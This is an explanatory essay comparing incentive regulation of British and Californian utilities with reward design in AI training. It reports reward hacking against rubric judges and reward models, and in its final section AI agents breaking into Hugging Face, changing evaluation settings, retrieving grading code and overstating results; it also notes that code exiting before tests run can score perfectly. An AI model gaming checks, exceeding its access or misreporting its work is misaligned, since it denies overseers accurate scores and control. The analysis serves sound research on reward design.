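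Ofgem tries to deal with this by estimating the risk of failure in each company's equipment and setting targets for reducing it. After two of the current settlement's five years, the groups had delivered between 22 and 36 percent of the required reduction. Northern Powergrid had delivered the least and had spent 13 percent less than its allowance. Every company forecasts that it will catch up. They may well, but for now Ofgem can't easily distinguish work a company has postponed from work it will never do.

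### Rewards built from checklists

AI developers have also responded to incomplete rewards by measuring more things. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether medical advice is good. So developers write a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each question, and have another AI model judge which criteria an answer meets. The reward is usually a weighted share:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

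Here s is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Because the formula divides by the total weight, a rubric works like a fixed pot of money. Adding ten criteria to a rubric of 30, all equally weighted, reduces each one's share of the reward from a thirtieth to a fortieth.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a model trains on such a reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on medical and scientific questions, and had three leading models from different companies check the judge's work. With a weak judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Early in the medical training, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end this had risen to 65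 percent. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Better judging did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 percent depended on whether the answer was correct or avoided something undesirable. Mahmoud and colleagues say this imbalance is only a plausible cause, since they did not train a model on more balanced rubrics.

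*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the fault lies instead in adding up the criteria. It reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and scoring its answers against separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on ordinary rubrics but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the doctors' criteria. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

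Edits to the untrained model's answers showed why. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, but deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The researchers sorted the same criteria, unchanged, into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, so each group in effect became a minimum standard. The score on the doctors' criteria rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the drop. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that cancel the credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. But having the judge give a single score for the whole checklist worked about as well, so the all-or-nothing rule may not explain the gain. Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference.

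A unit rate works for power cuts because avoiding one minute of outage is worth about the same whatever happens to the other minutes. The value of a piece of medical advice depends on the rest of the advice. A reminder to give the baby fluids is worth little to a parent who should have gone straight to hospital, and a fixed reward for the reminder can't reflect that. Grouping the criteria helps somewhat, but credit still adds up across groups, and even with the best of these rewards, the model scored far lower on the doctors' criteria than it had before training.

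Developers can also keep changing which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. Without dropout, a stronger judge's score on unfamiliar questions rose and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. For the largest model tested, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on scientific ones. The best score reached at any point barely changed, so the method mainly slowed the decline. Dropping 60 percent did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained to cover what matters. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

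None of these experiments trained the same model on a short and a long version of one rubric, so they don't directly measure the effect of adding criteria. They do show that training on a long checklist can make a model worse, even when a good judge applies the checklist. An extra criterion is most likely to help if it penalises a fault that the others encourage, such as burying the important advice.

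### Several rewards at once

Developers often combine a few broad objectives, either in place of a long checklist or alongside one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the makers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese language model, combined rewards for checkable answers, rewards from a learned model of people's preferences and a reward for length. The weights on such rewards resemble unit rates but work less reliably. A widely used training method called GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that this favours whichever reward varies most between answers, regardless of its importance.

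The difficulty of each goal matters too. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while accuracy at first fell. To correct the balance in a 7-billion-parameter model, they halved the weight on length, but this hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Then they gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. The table shows the larger model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, including results for their own method, GDPO, which rescales each reward separately before adding them.

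| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Making the easy reward depend on the hard one improved accuracy under both methods but led to more long answers. It also made the effect of changing the weight on length more predictable. Similarly, a regulator could pay a bonus for polite call centres only to companies that keep the power on.

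## Weakening the incentive

When a regulator has no reliable measure of quality, as with pipes that may not burst for decades, it can reduce the company's reward for cutting costs instead of adding a quality term. The company then gains less from cutting the wrong costs, but it also has less reason to look for savings that harm nobody.

### A scale from 0 to 1

Incentive strength, the share b in the earlier equation R = a + (1 − b)C, runs from 0 to 1. When a equals b times an allowance for the whole period, the payment rule becomes

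revenue = spending + b × (allowance − spending)

Suppose the allowance is £100 million and the company spends £90 million.

| Incentive strength, b | Customers pay | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all costs passed through) | £90m | £0 |
| 0.5 | £95m | £5m |
| 1 (pure price cap) | £100m | £10m |

The rule shares overspending too. If the company spends £110 million when b is 0.5, it loses £5 million and customers pay the other £5 million.

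### Effort and profit

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed why a regulator might choose a b between the two extremes. In a simple example, a network costs either £100 million or £80 million a year to run before any savings. The company knows which, but the regulator thinks the two are equally likely. Managers can cut costs by £e million, but they dislike the effort as much as losing £e²/40 million, so they stop at e = 20b. The regulator has to use one formula for both cases and make it generous enough for the expensive network to break even.

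| b | Savings | Bill, expensive network | Bill, cheap network | Average bill | Excess profit, cheap network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £100m | £80m | £90m | £0 |
| 0.5 | £10m | £92.5m | £82.5m | £87.5m | £10m |
| 1 | £20m | £90m | £90m | £90m | £20m |

The price cap produces the largest savings, yet customers pay as much on average as they would with no incentive at all, because the owner of a cheap network pockets the difference. They do best at 0.5. If the two possible costs were only £4 million apart, they would do best at 0.9, so a better-informed regulator can afford a stronger incentive. The answer also depends on how much the regulator minds the profit. Someone who valued a pound of profit as highly as a pound off the bill would always choose 1. (Laffont and Tirole go on to let firms choose their own sharing rate, which is the subject of "Menus of contracts".)

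Unmeasured quality is another reason to set b low. A company that skips £1 million of repairs gains £1 million under a price cap but only £250,000 when b is 0.25, which may not be worth the complaints. The multitask example also supports a low b, though the telephone evidence on repair times only partly agrees.

### What strong incentives have saved

The case for a high b rests on measured savings, which are real but smaller and less certain than the theory might suggest. *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry* (Ai and Sappington, 2002) compared American states between 1986 and 1999. Costs were generally lower where the state had suspended rate cases for a time. Under price caps and earnings sharing, they were lower only where local competition was intense enough. So the formula alone may not have made a monopoly that faced little competition look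 for savings.

*State Performance-Based Regulation Using Multiyear Rate Plans for U.S. Electric Utilities* (Lowry, Makos and colleagues, 2017) concludes that plans which limit rate cases to about one every four or five years could plausibly cut costs by 3 to 10 percent after ten years, or at most about 1 percent a year. It draws on a numerical model of incentives and a comparison of productivity trends, in which utilities that went many years without a rate case improved significantly faster than the rest. One weakness of the comparison, evident from the report's own account, is that utilities ask for rate cases when business conditions are bad, and bad conditions can slow productivity anyway.

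Domah and Pollitt (2001) found that privatising British electricity distribution brought significant net benefits, but that these were unevenly shared. They estimated that customers began to gain only in 2000, ten years after the reform. This fits the example above, in which a strong incentive produces savings that go first to the company. As with their findings on service, though, the cap may explain only part of the gain.

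### Sharing, bands and caps

Regulators rarely apply the same b to every pound. Many earnings-sharing schemes have a dead band, a range around the target return within which the company keeps all of any gain and bears all of any loss. Some plans have an "off-ramp", which reopens the whole plan if returns become extreme. Others cap the reward for a single measure, as Italy did for power cuts.

Ofgem's current limit on total returns combines several of these. A company keeps all of the first 3 percentage points by which its return on equity beats the baseline, half of the next point and a tenth of anything beyond that. One that beats the baseline by 5 points therefore keeps 3.6. Shortfalls are treated the same way. If the company already shares cost savings equally with customers, an extra pound saved is worth 50p to it within the first 3 points, 25p within the fourth and 5p beyond that. At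 5p the company has little reason to save more, and one doing very badly has equally little reason to recover.

Steps also give companies a reason to move profit between years. Suppose a scheme has a dead band of 1 point and each year splits any profit above it equally between the company and its customers. A company that beats its target by 2 points one year and 0 the next keeps 1.5. If it can shift some spending into the good year and report 1 point in each, it keeps 2 and customers get nothing.

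### Ofgem's outperformance wedge

In December 2020 Ofgem tried another way of weakening the incentive for Britain's transmission and gas distribution companies. They had usually beaten their targets, and Ofgem expected them to do so again, so it deducted 0.25 percentage points, the "outperformance wedge", from their allowed return on equity. It promised a refund to any company that failed to beat its targets by that much.

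Burns (2021), in *Incentive Implications of Ofgem's Outperformance Wedge*, called this "bad incentive design". Burns had co-written the 2018 report that inspired the wedge, but had disagreed with his co-authors on this recommendation. His consultancy also worked for the networks' trade body, so he is not a neutral critic, but his argument about the refund is sound. A company that merely met its targets would get 0.25 points back, one that beat them by 0.1 would get 0.15 back, and one that beat them by 0.25 would get nothing back. All three would end up with the same return, so b is zero over that range. A company that could beat its targets by at most 0.3 points would gain only 0.05 points from doing so, and might well prefer what Burns, borrowing from the economist John Hicks, calls a "quiet life".

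This criticism applies less to the deduction alone. It changes a in the equation but not b, unless companies expect good results now to bring a bigger deduction next time. Burns thinks they will, and he cites his firm's estimate that customers would lose overall if annual productivity growth fell only from 1.3 to 1.26 percent. He views the limit on total returns much more favorably, considering it less distorting and a pragmatic way to stop very high profits from discrediting the whole system.

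The companies appealed to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In October 2021 it ruled in favour of all of them, finding that the regulator was wrong to impose the wedge (CMA, *Energy appeals Summary of final determination*, 2021).

### Holding a model near its starting point

A developer doesn't pay a model out of customers' bills, so the profit side of Laffont and Tirole's trade-off has no real counterpart in training. The argument for weakening incentives when some aspects of quality are unmeasured still applies. But halving every score may achieve little, because common training methods rescale the scores and the model has no cost of effort to offset them. Developers instead limit how far training can move the model from a reference model, usually the model as it was when training began.

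The standard tool is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how differently two models spread probability over possible answers:

KL = sum over all answers of p × log(p/q)

Here p is the trained model's probability for an answer and q is the reference model's. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, and the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to q × exp(reward/β). *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference model answers a political question with a slant 90 percent of the time and neutrally 10 percent of the time. The slanted answer earns a reward of 1 and the neutral one 2. With β at 1, the neutral answer's probability rises only to 23 percent, while with β at 0.25 it would rise to 86 percent. So 1/β works much like b, and a strong penalty preserves the reference model's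 faults as well as its strengths.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves away. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them, and smaller proxy models learned from its judgements. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the gold score rose and then fell. When the method was to generate n answers and pick the one the proxy liked best, the gain followed

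gain = d × (A − B × d), where d = √KL

The gain in gold score peaks at d = A/2B and is gone by d = A/B. Larger proxies and more data gave better results. For a given distance from the reference model, the penalty did not improve the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The same pattern appears beyond the GPT-3 models of that study. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw the reward model's score climb continuously in clinical counselling and creative writing while outside benchmarks eventually declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the safe distance for optimization should grow only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons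 behind the reward, and the achievable gain with the square root of that logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would roughly double the safe distance and raise the gain by about 40 percent. Their experiments also used a gold model, and selected or reweighted answers instead of training on them.

### When the penalty protects and when it fails

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, asked what a distance penalty can guarantee. They call a reward a proxy if it has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations that a starting policy (a way of behaving) normally reaches. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes among human drivers. But when they trained self-driving cars on it, the cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left everyone else waiting. Their theorem gives a floor, with both gains in standard deviations:

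true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The distance χ² is based on the ratio of how often the policy takes each action after training to how often it did before. It is the average of that ratio over the trained policy's actions, minus 1. If every action it takes is twice as common as before, χ² is 1. At that distance, with r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any true gain.

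The theorem measures the distance between policies by the situations they reach, while the usual penalty compares only the choices they make in each situation. Small differences in choice can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, slightly smaller insulin doses led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table gives true reward, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
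|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevented the disaster in the top row, but the usual one did not really improve on the starting policy for the pandemic or insulin. For a chatbot giving single answers, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, and only the formula differs. These figures use the best of several penalty strengths tried. A developer who cannot observe the true reward would have to guess which strength is best. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst reward that fits the assumed correlation. This leads to a slightly altered version of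 the proxy reward with a distance penalty, which did better in the worst case.

A KL penalty can fail completely if a few answers get extremely high scores by mistake. Suppose the reference model gives a certain worthless answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores it at 10,000. Giving that answer 1 percent of the time raises the average reward by 99, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.04. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not very rare, a model can earn unlimited reward while staying almost identical to the reference model and being no more useful. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty leads to better outcomes. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, but they doubt that real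 errors are independent of quality.

### Capping the reward

A ceiling on the reward rules out this failure, since no answer can score 10,000. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a gradual ceiling. The method subtracts a reference answer's score from each answer's score and puts the difference through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The first point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward and the fifth adds 0.01, a decline similar to that in Ofgem's shares.

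When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on the raw reward, another AI model preferred its answers to the starting model's only 0.1 percent of the time, after adjusting for length. Training with the curve raised this to 70.8 percent. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average resulted in zero percent, probably because the average rises as the model learns to exploit the reward, which raises the ceiling too. Wang and colleagues add that a ceiling limits how far the model drifts, but the arrangement of rewards below the ceiling determines whether it drifts in a useful direction.

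### Knowing when to stop

Penalties slow learning, just as a low b reduces effort. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks that a program can check. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by steering training away from solutions where a small change in the model changes the reward sharply, because they theorized that rewards are least accurate there.

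Stopping early avoids holding back optimization with a penalty, provided the developer can tell when to stop. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a detector found signs of reward hacking worked better than a KL penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model. *SimHack* (2026) describes a simulator that uses a few earlier training runs to predict when at least half of a new run's outputs will show hacking. For methods that choose among several generated answers, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the true reward has at most one peak, but finding it requires some samples of the true reward.

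*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The paper proves that no method using only the checker's verdicts and the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, because two tasks with different right answers can produce the same verdicts, and a correction that helps on one will hurt on the other. A distance penalty uses only this record, so it can limit the damage but cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones. In the paper's experiments, checking whether some of the accepted answers were correct allowed training to reduce the errors and increase the correct answers together.

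## How companies and AI agents falsified the figures

Even a formula with good measures and sensible rates fails if the company supplies wrong figures. Companies have done this by choosing which cases were measured, exploiting a rule about missing measurements, and making false reports. A weaker incentive reduces what a company gains from a false figure.

Suppose 60 of a company's 100 customers are satisfied, and its income depends on that share. Its staff know who the 20 angriest customers are.

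| What the staff do | Calculation | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Keep the 20 off the survey list | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Make the 20 unreachable, when the rules count an unreachable customer as satisfied | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Record the 20 as satisfied | 80 of 100 | 80% |

Exploiting the rule about unreachable customers raises the score as much as lying does, even though every answer on file is genuine. In practice the methods overlap, because staff who tamper with a sample may also have to lie to explain it.

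### Edison's customer survey

Southern California Edison supplies electricity to about 13 million people. From 1997, part of its income depended on how satisfied they were. An independent survey company telephoned customers and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, or "5+" if the service had delighted them. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008), the score was the percentage of answers that were 5 or 5+, averaged across planning, field visits, telephone centres and local offices. The benchmark was 64 percent, and a score within 3 points of it had no effect on income. Above that band, the rule was

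yearly reward = $2 million × (score − 67), up to $10 million

A score of 70 percent earned $6 million. Penalties worked the same way below 61 percent. A separate rule cancelled the whole reward if any one area, such as planning, scored below 56 percent.

Edison's planners design the connections for new buildings, road widening and similar jobs. Twice a month the company sent the survey firm a random selection of these jobs, each with a contact number. The firm's software discarded incomplete numbers, toll-free numbers and others it could not use, and interviewers reached a small share of the rest. Planners knew what the software rejected, so when they expected a bad rating, some kept the customer out of the sample by leaving the number blank, typing letters into the field or scrambling the digits. Others entered their own number or that of a colleague, a relative or somebody on a "5+ Customer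 List", which could produce a false answer.

Planners could also bias the sample without recording anything false. Building jobs involve many people, and several planners recalled being told to name whoever would give the best rating, such as the worker digging the ditch or laying the sprinklers. Managers also encouraged what the company called "selling the survey". Planners handed out mugs and golf balls with 5+ slogans and mentioned the rating each time they dealt with a customer. Some told customers that anything below 5 was a failure. This was fairly accurate, since the formula rewarded a 4 no more than a 3.

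Meter readers had even more control over the sample. Each carried a device with a button to press after a "meaningful or memorable" conversation with a customer, good or bad. The meter-reading survey covered only customers flagged this way. A reader could keep a customer out of the survey by not pressing the button after an argument, and nobody could check. Edison offered to return the $2.4 million in rewards for meter reading. The decision describes an opportunity to cheat but does not prove how often meter readers took it.

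According to Edison, most of the planners had never heard of the Commission's formula. They wanted high scores because their own evaluations and bonuses depended on them. A formula can therefore lead people who don't know it exists to falsify figures, if their employer passes the incentive on to them.

### The dispute over how much the scores changed

Edison admitted the cheating but, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine*, told the Commission that the rigged surveys and false safety data had done little harm and were not widespread. It argued that interviewers completed a survey for only about 1.6 percent of the planning jobs on the list, so a planner would have to alter 62 of them, on average, to affect a single interview.

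The arithmetic is right but does not support the conclusion, because removing unhappy customers from a list raises the satisfied percentage by the same amount whether interviewers call 1 percent of the list or half of it. Suppose 65 percent of planning customers would have answered 5 or 5+, and planners hid a fifth of the others. The planning score would rise from 65 to about 70, raising the average over all four areas by 1.25 points, which could be worth $2.5 million a year.

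To do this, planners would have had to hide 7 percent of the jobs. In 2002 Edison sent the survey firm 83,791 jobs. The company counted 7,694 records from that year with invalid numbers it could not explain, equal to about 9 percent of the jobs. If most of those were deliberate, the cheating was large enough to matter, but if they were typing errors, the scores barely changed.

Edison had better evidence than the 1.6 percent. Scores did not fall noticeably in 2004 and 2005, after the practices stopped. Offices short of planners also had lower scores, as one would expect if the survey still partly measured service. But the number of planners rose from 175 in 2001 to 296 in 2004, so a real improvement in service could have hidden the effect of ending the fraud.

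The Commission based its conclusion on earlier years. About half of the planners had retired in 1996 and the workload had grown, yet scores were higher in 1998 to 2000 than in 1994 and 1995. The Commission concluded that manipulation was the only reasonable explanation. In response to evidence about understaffed offices, it inferred that the manipulation must have been even greater than the evidence showed, to make up for those offices' low scores. This argument was weaker because it would have counted both high and low scores against the company.

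Neither side could produce the true scores. The California Public Utilities Commission found it "impossible to reconstruct the events of 1997-2003" because of the fraud. Its investigators wanted to charge Edison $56 million in the formula's penalties for poor service and safety, but the Commission refused because it thought it was too speculative to infer how bad the real results had been. The Commission could take back the rewards but not impose any penalties that honest figures would have triggered.

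### Edison's injury count

The same formula rewarded Edison for having fewer injured employees. It added together first-aid cases, such as a cut that needs a plaster, and the more serious injuries that California law requires employers to record. The first benchmark was 13 cases for every 200,000 hours worked, and the Commission later tightened it. The company reported these totals:

| Year | First-aid cases | More serious injuries |
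|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 511 | 702 |
| 1998 | 320 | 684 |
| 1999 | 227 | 586 |
| 2000 | 174 | 457 |
| 2001 | 96 | 413 |
| 2002 | 72 | 299 |

Edison's reported first-aid cases fell by 86 percent and its reported serious injuries by 57 percent. Every year it reported fewer minor injuries than serious ones, which is very unlikely in a company whose employees climb poles and dig trenches. A traditional rule of thumb in workplace safety is that there are about ten minor injuries for each serious one. This crude ratio would imply around 3,000 first-aid cases in 2002. Edison reported 72, a total that excluded 185 cases at a single power station, Mohave.

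An injury that nobody reports adds nothing to the injury count. Some Edison employees treated themselves, went to their own doctors or took the time off as sick leave or holiday, and some supervisors advised them to. Team bonuses made this worse, because one person's report could cost everyone money. The Los Angeles Times reported that managers at the San Onofre nuclear plant pressed doctors to close wounds with adhesive strips instead of stitches. In California, strips count as first aid, while stitches count as medical treatment, which employers must record. The Commission's formula counted first-aid and medical-treatment cases equally, so this substitution alone gained Edison nothing under it. But staff bonuses depended only on the more serious injuries, and Edison's own investigation found that employees and managers cared mainly about those bonuses.

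Part of the problem was poor record-keeping that began before the formula. Edison had never recorded all its first-aid cases, even from 1987 to 1993, the years used to set the benchmark. The manager who designed the safety incentive testified that he had no clear definition of first aid in mind at the time. The company argued that no employer of more than 12,000 people could log every use of a plaster.

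That explains why the reported injury numbers were too low, but not why they kept falling. If Edison had always missed the same share of injuries, its benchmark and its results would have been too low by the same proportion, and the error would have earned it nothing. To earn a reward, it had to either reduce injuries or leave a growing share of them unreported. An internal audit in 1999 found more than 100 serious injuries missing from the previous year's log. Adding them turned a reported fall of 8 percent into a rise of at least 4 percent.

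The Commission ordered Edison to refund customers $80.7 million. This consisted of $28 million in satisfaction rewards, $20 million in safety rewards and $32.7 million that customers had paid towards staff bonuses based on the same unreliable data. Edison also had to give up $35 million in rewards it had claimed but not yet received, and pay a $30 million fine. It had proposed a total of $51.9 million.

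### Southern Water's no-flow visits

In Southern Water's case, a written rule covered missing data. The company treats sewage in the south of England, and the permits for about 300 of its 365 treatment works set numerical limits, including limits on pollution in the treated water. Since 2009, sewerage companies have taken their own samples to check whether they meet these limits. Sometimes a sampler finds nothing flowing, as can happen at a small works outside the busy morning and evening hours. Two sampling programmes treated such a visit differently, according to a notice from the water regulator, Ofwat (2019). Under European rules on urban wastewater, the company had to choose another date. Under the self-monitoring programme, guidance from the Environment Agency, which issues the permits, counted the visit as a pass and required no second attempt.

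From 2010 to 2017, staff created no-flow visits on purpose:

1. They found out when a sample was due. Lists of coming sample dates circulated within the company, which did not keep the schedule from the people who ran the works.
2. They made sure that no treated water would reach the sampling point. They took wastewater away by tanker, pumped it round again inside the works, sent it to storm tanks too early or switched off the pumping stations that fed the works.
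3. The sampler found no flow, and the visit counted as a pass.
4. The company gave the Environment Agency false reasons for the missing flow.
5. It then told Ofwat how many works had failed their permits, and Ofwat used that number to calculate penalties.

The scheme began with tampering and ended with false statements. Between those steps, the sampler could accurately record what was there and still help produce a false result.

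Small changes in the reported figures could greatly change a company's penalty. For 2013–14, Southern Water had reported that 5 of its 298 works failed. After it counted the visits that staff had probably faked, the number rose to 12. Partly because of that correction, the company would have owed about £58 million in penalties for 2011 to 2014. For 2015–16, the penalty depended on the share of the population served by failing works. It started when that share exceeded 0.1 percent and reached its maximum of £16.8 million at 0.2 percent, so a company near the threshold could save millions by hiding a problem at one modest-sized works. Southern Water had reported no failures on this measure, but the corrected share was 2.6 percent.

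Southern Water avoided £75 million in penalties and had to return £91.2 million to customers, a figure that also allows for the years of delay. In its final decision that October, Ofwat (2019) set a further penalty of £37.7 million for the misconduct itself, but reduced it to £3 million because the company agreed to compensate customers instead. This raised the total returned to customers to about £123 million.

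Investigators could reconstruct more at Southern Water than at Edison, because emails, tanker records and electronic readings from the works had survived. Southern Water examined 584 no-flow visits and rated the lack of flow as highly likely to be artificial in 99 of them and probably artificial in another 71. But nobody can now test water that never reached the sampling point, so the corrected figures show how many works may have broken their permits but not how polluted the water was.

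The faked visits also hid underinvestment. Engineers who reviewed ten of the works for Ofwat found that equipment failed repeatedly and repairs came late, even after several permit breaches. Making sure a sampler found no water was quicker than replacing a treatment plant, and some employees said that senior managers had pressed them to do it.

In a July 2026 case about different conduct, Mr Justice Johnson fined Southern Water £7,127,083 for 13 offences at its pumping stations in Margate and Broadstairs (Johnson 2026, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson*). Most of the offences involved discharges of untreated sewage between 2019 and 2021. Three counts were for failing to report discharges properly, which the permits required the company to do within 24 hours. The judge imposed no separate penalty for these.

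The late reports may have reduced the fine. After a discharge in July 2019, the company took 32 hours to notify the authorities effectively. By then the tide had come in and out twice, which made the damage hard to assess. Johnson accepted that the delay might partly explain why there was no direct evidence of sewage on the beach. But he needed proof to the criminal standard, so he put the incident in a lower category of harm than the Environment Agency wanted. He fined the company about £604,000 for it. On his scale, the higher category would have led to a fine of about £1.64 million.

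### Light bulbs and lost electricity

A company can also submit a false figure that somebody else produced. Edison earned rewards for helping customers save electricity, and from 2017 to 2019 it paid manufacturers for efficient light bulbs that they shipped to shops. The number of bulbs shipped was a proxy for the number that customers would use. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Ordering Remedies for Southern California Edison Company's Mismanagement* (2022) reports that independent evaluators noticed that small grocery and discount stores had supposedly received enormous deliveries. The shipments reported for 2017 exceeded other data's total for all light-bulb sales in California. The evaluators could not account for about 29.5 million of Edison's bulbs from the three years.

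Consultants hired by Edison's parent company found that manufacturers had reused photographs as proof of delivery to different shops or on different dates, and that some signatures appeared more than once. According to Edison, the consultants found no evidence of fraud or collusion by its employees or the manufacturers. But some employees had known since at least 2017 that shops had too many bulbs. The company did no inspections in 2018, and its quality team removed inspection results from the quarterly reports to management.

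Edison may not have invented the number of bulbs, but the California Public Utilities Commission punished it mainly for continuing to use the number after a warning gave it good reason to think the number was wrong. A draft of the evaluation appeared in March 2019, and Edison went on filing reports for 2018 and 2019 without reducing the savings it claimed. Edison argued that no procedure existed for correcting a report, and the Commission replied that utilities routinely revise their filings. The Commission ordered Edison to credit customers with $76.1 million in programme costs, return $6.8 million in rewards and pay a fine of $19.06 million.

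Ofgem had to abandon an incentive because of honest errors. It wanted to reward Britain's local networks for losing less electricity on the way to customers' meters. Nobody measures those losses directly, so the networks calculate them as the electricity that enters the network minus the use that suppliers record for their customers. Suppliers estimate some of that use and correct it later, and around 2010 they made large corrections for past errors by adjusting their current figures.

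Losses are calculated by subtracting recorded use from the energy entering the network, so a small change in recorded use can cause a much larger percentage change in losses. If 100 units enter a network and meters record 94, losses are 6. Lowering the recorded use by 1 percent raises losses to 6.94, an increase of 16 percent, even though the network hasn't changed. In 2012 Ofgem decided not to activate the losses incentive it had planned for 2010 to 2015. Under that incentive, a company could have gained or lost more from a supplier's bookkeeping than from better equipment. It would also have had a reason to push for corrections that favored it.

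### AI agents and their scores

AI agents have interfered with their own evaluations too. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

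Similar knowledge made the schemes at the two utilities possible. Planners who knew which telephone numbers the software rejected could choose whom the survey reached, and operators who knew the sampling dates could make sure there was nothing to sample. The utilities' staff learned this through their ordinary work, whereas the agents tried to get such knowledge by breaking in.

On 19 July, five agents went further, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). They ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Changing the settings most closely resembles Southern Water's no-flow visits, because both interfere with the measurement without changing the quality of the work. The match isn't exact, because these accounts don't describe an agent turning a missing result into a pass. Software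 tests can allow this, though. If a test program checks only for recorded failures, code that stops the program before any test runs will get a perfect score.

These agents were being evaluated, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of what happens in training. An unnoticed change to the scoring would do more damage during training, because the higher score would make the model more likely to tamper again.

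Research agents have also misreported their own results. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and the models had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and that the models' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch AI could compare the write-ups with the methods' actual results, but a developer who based the reward on the write-ups alone would have rewarded the overstatement, much as Edison's customers paid for bulbs that nobody could find.

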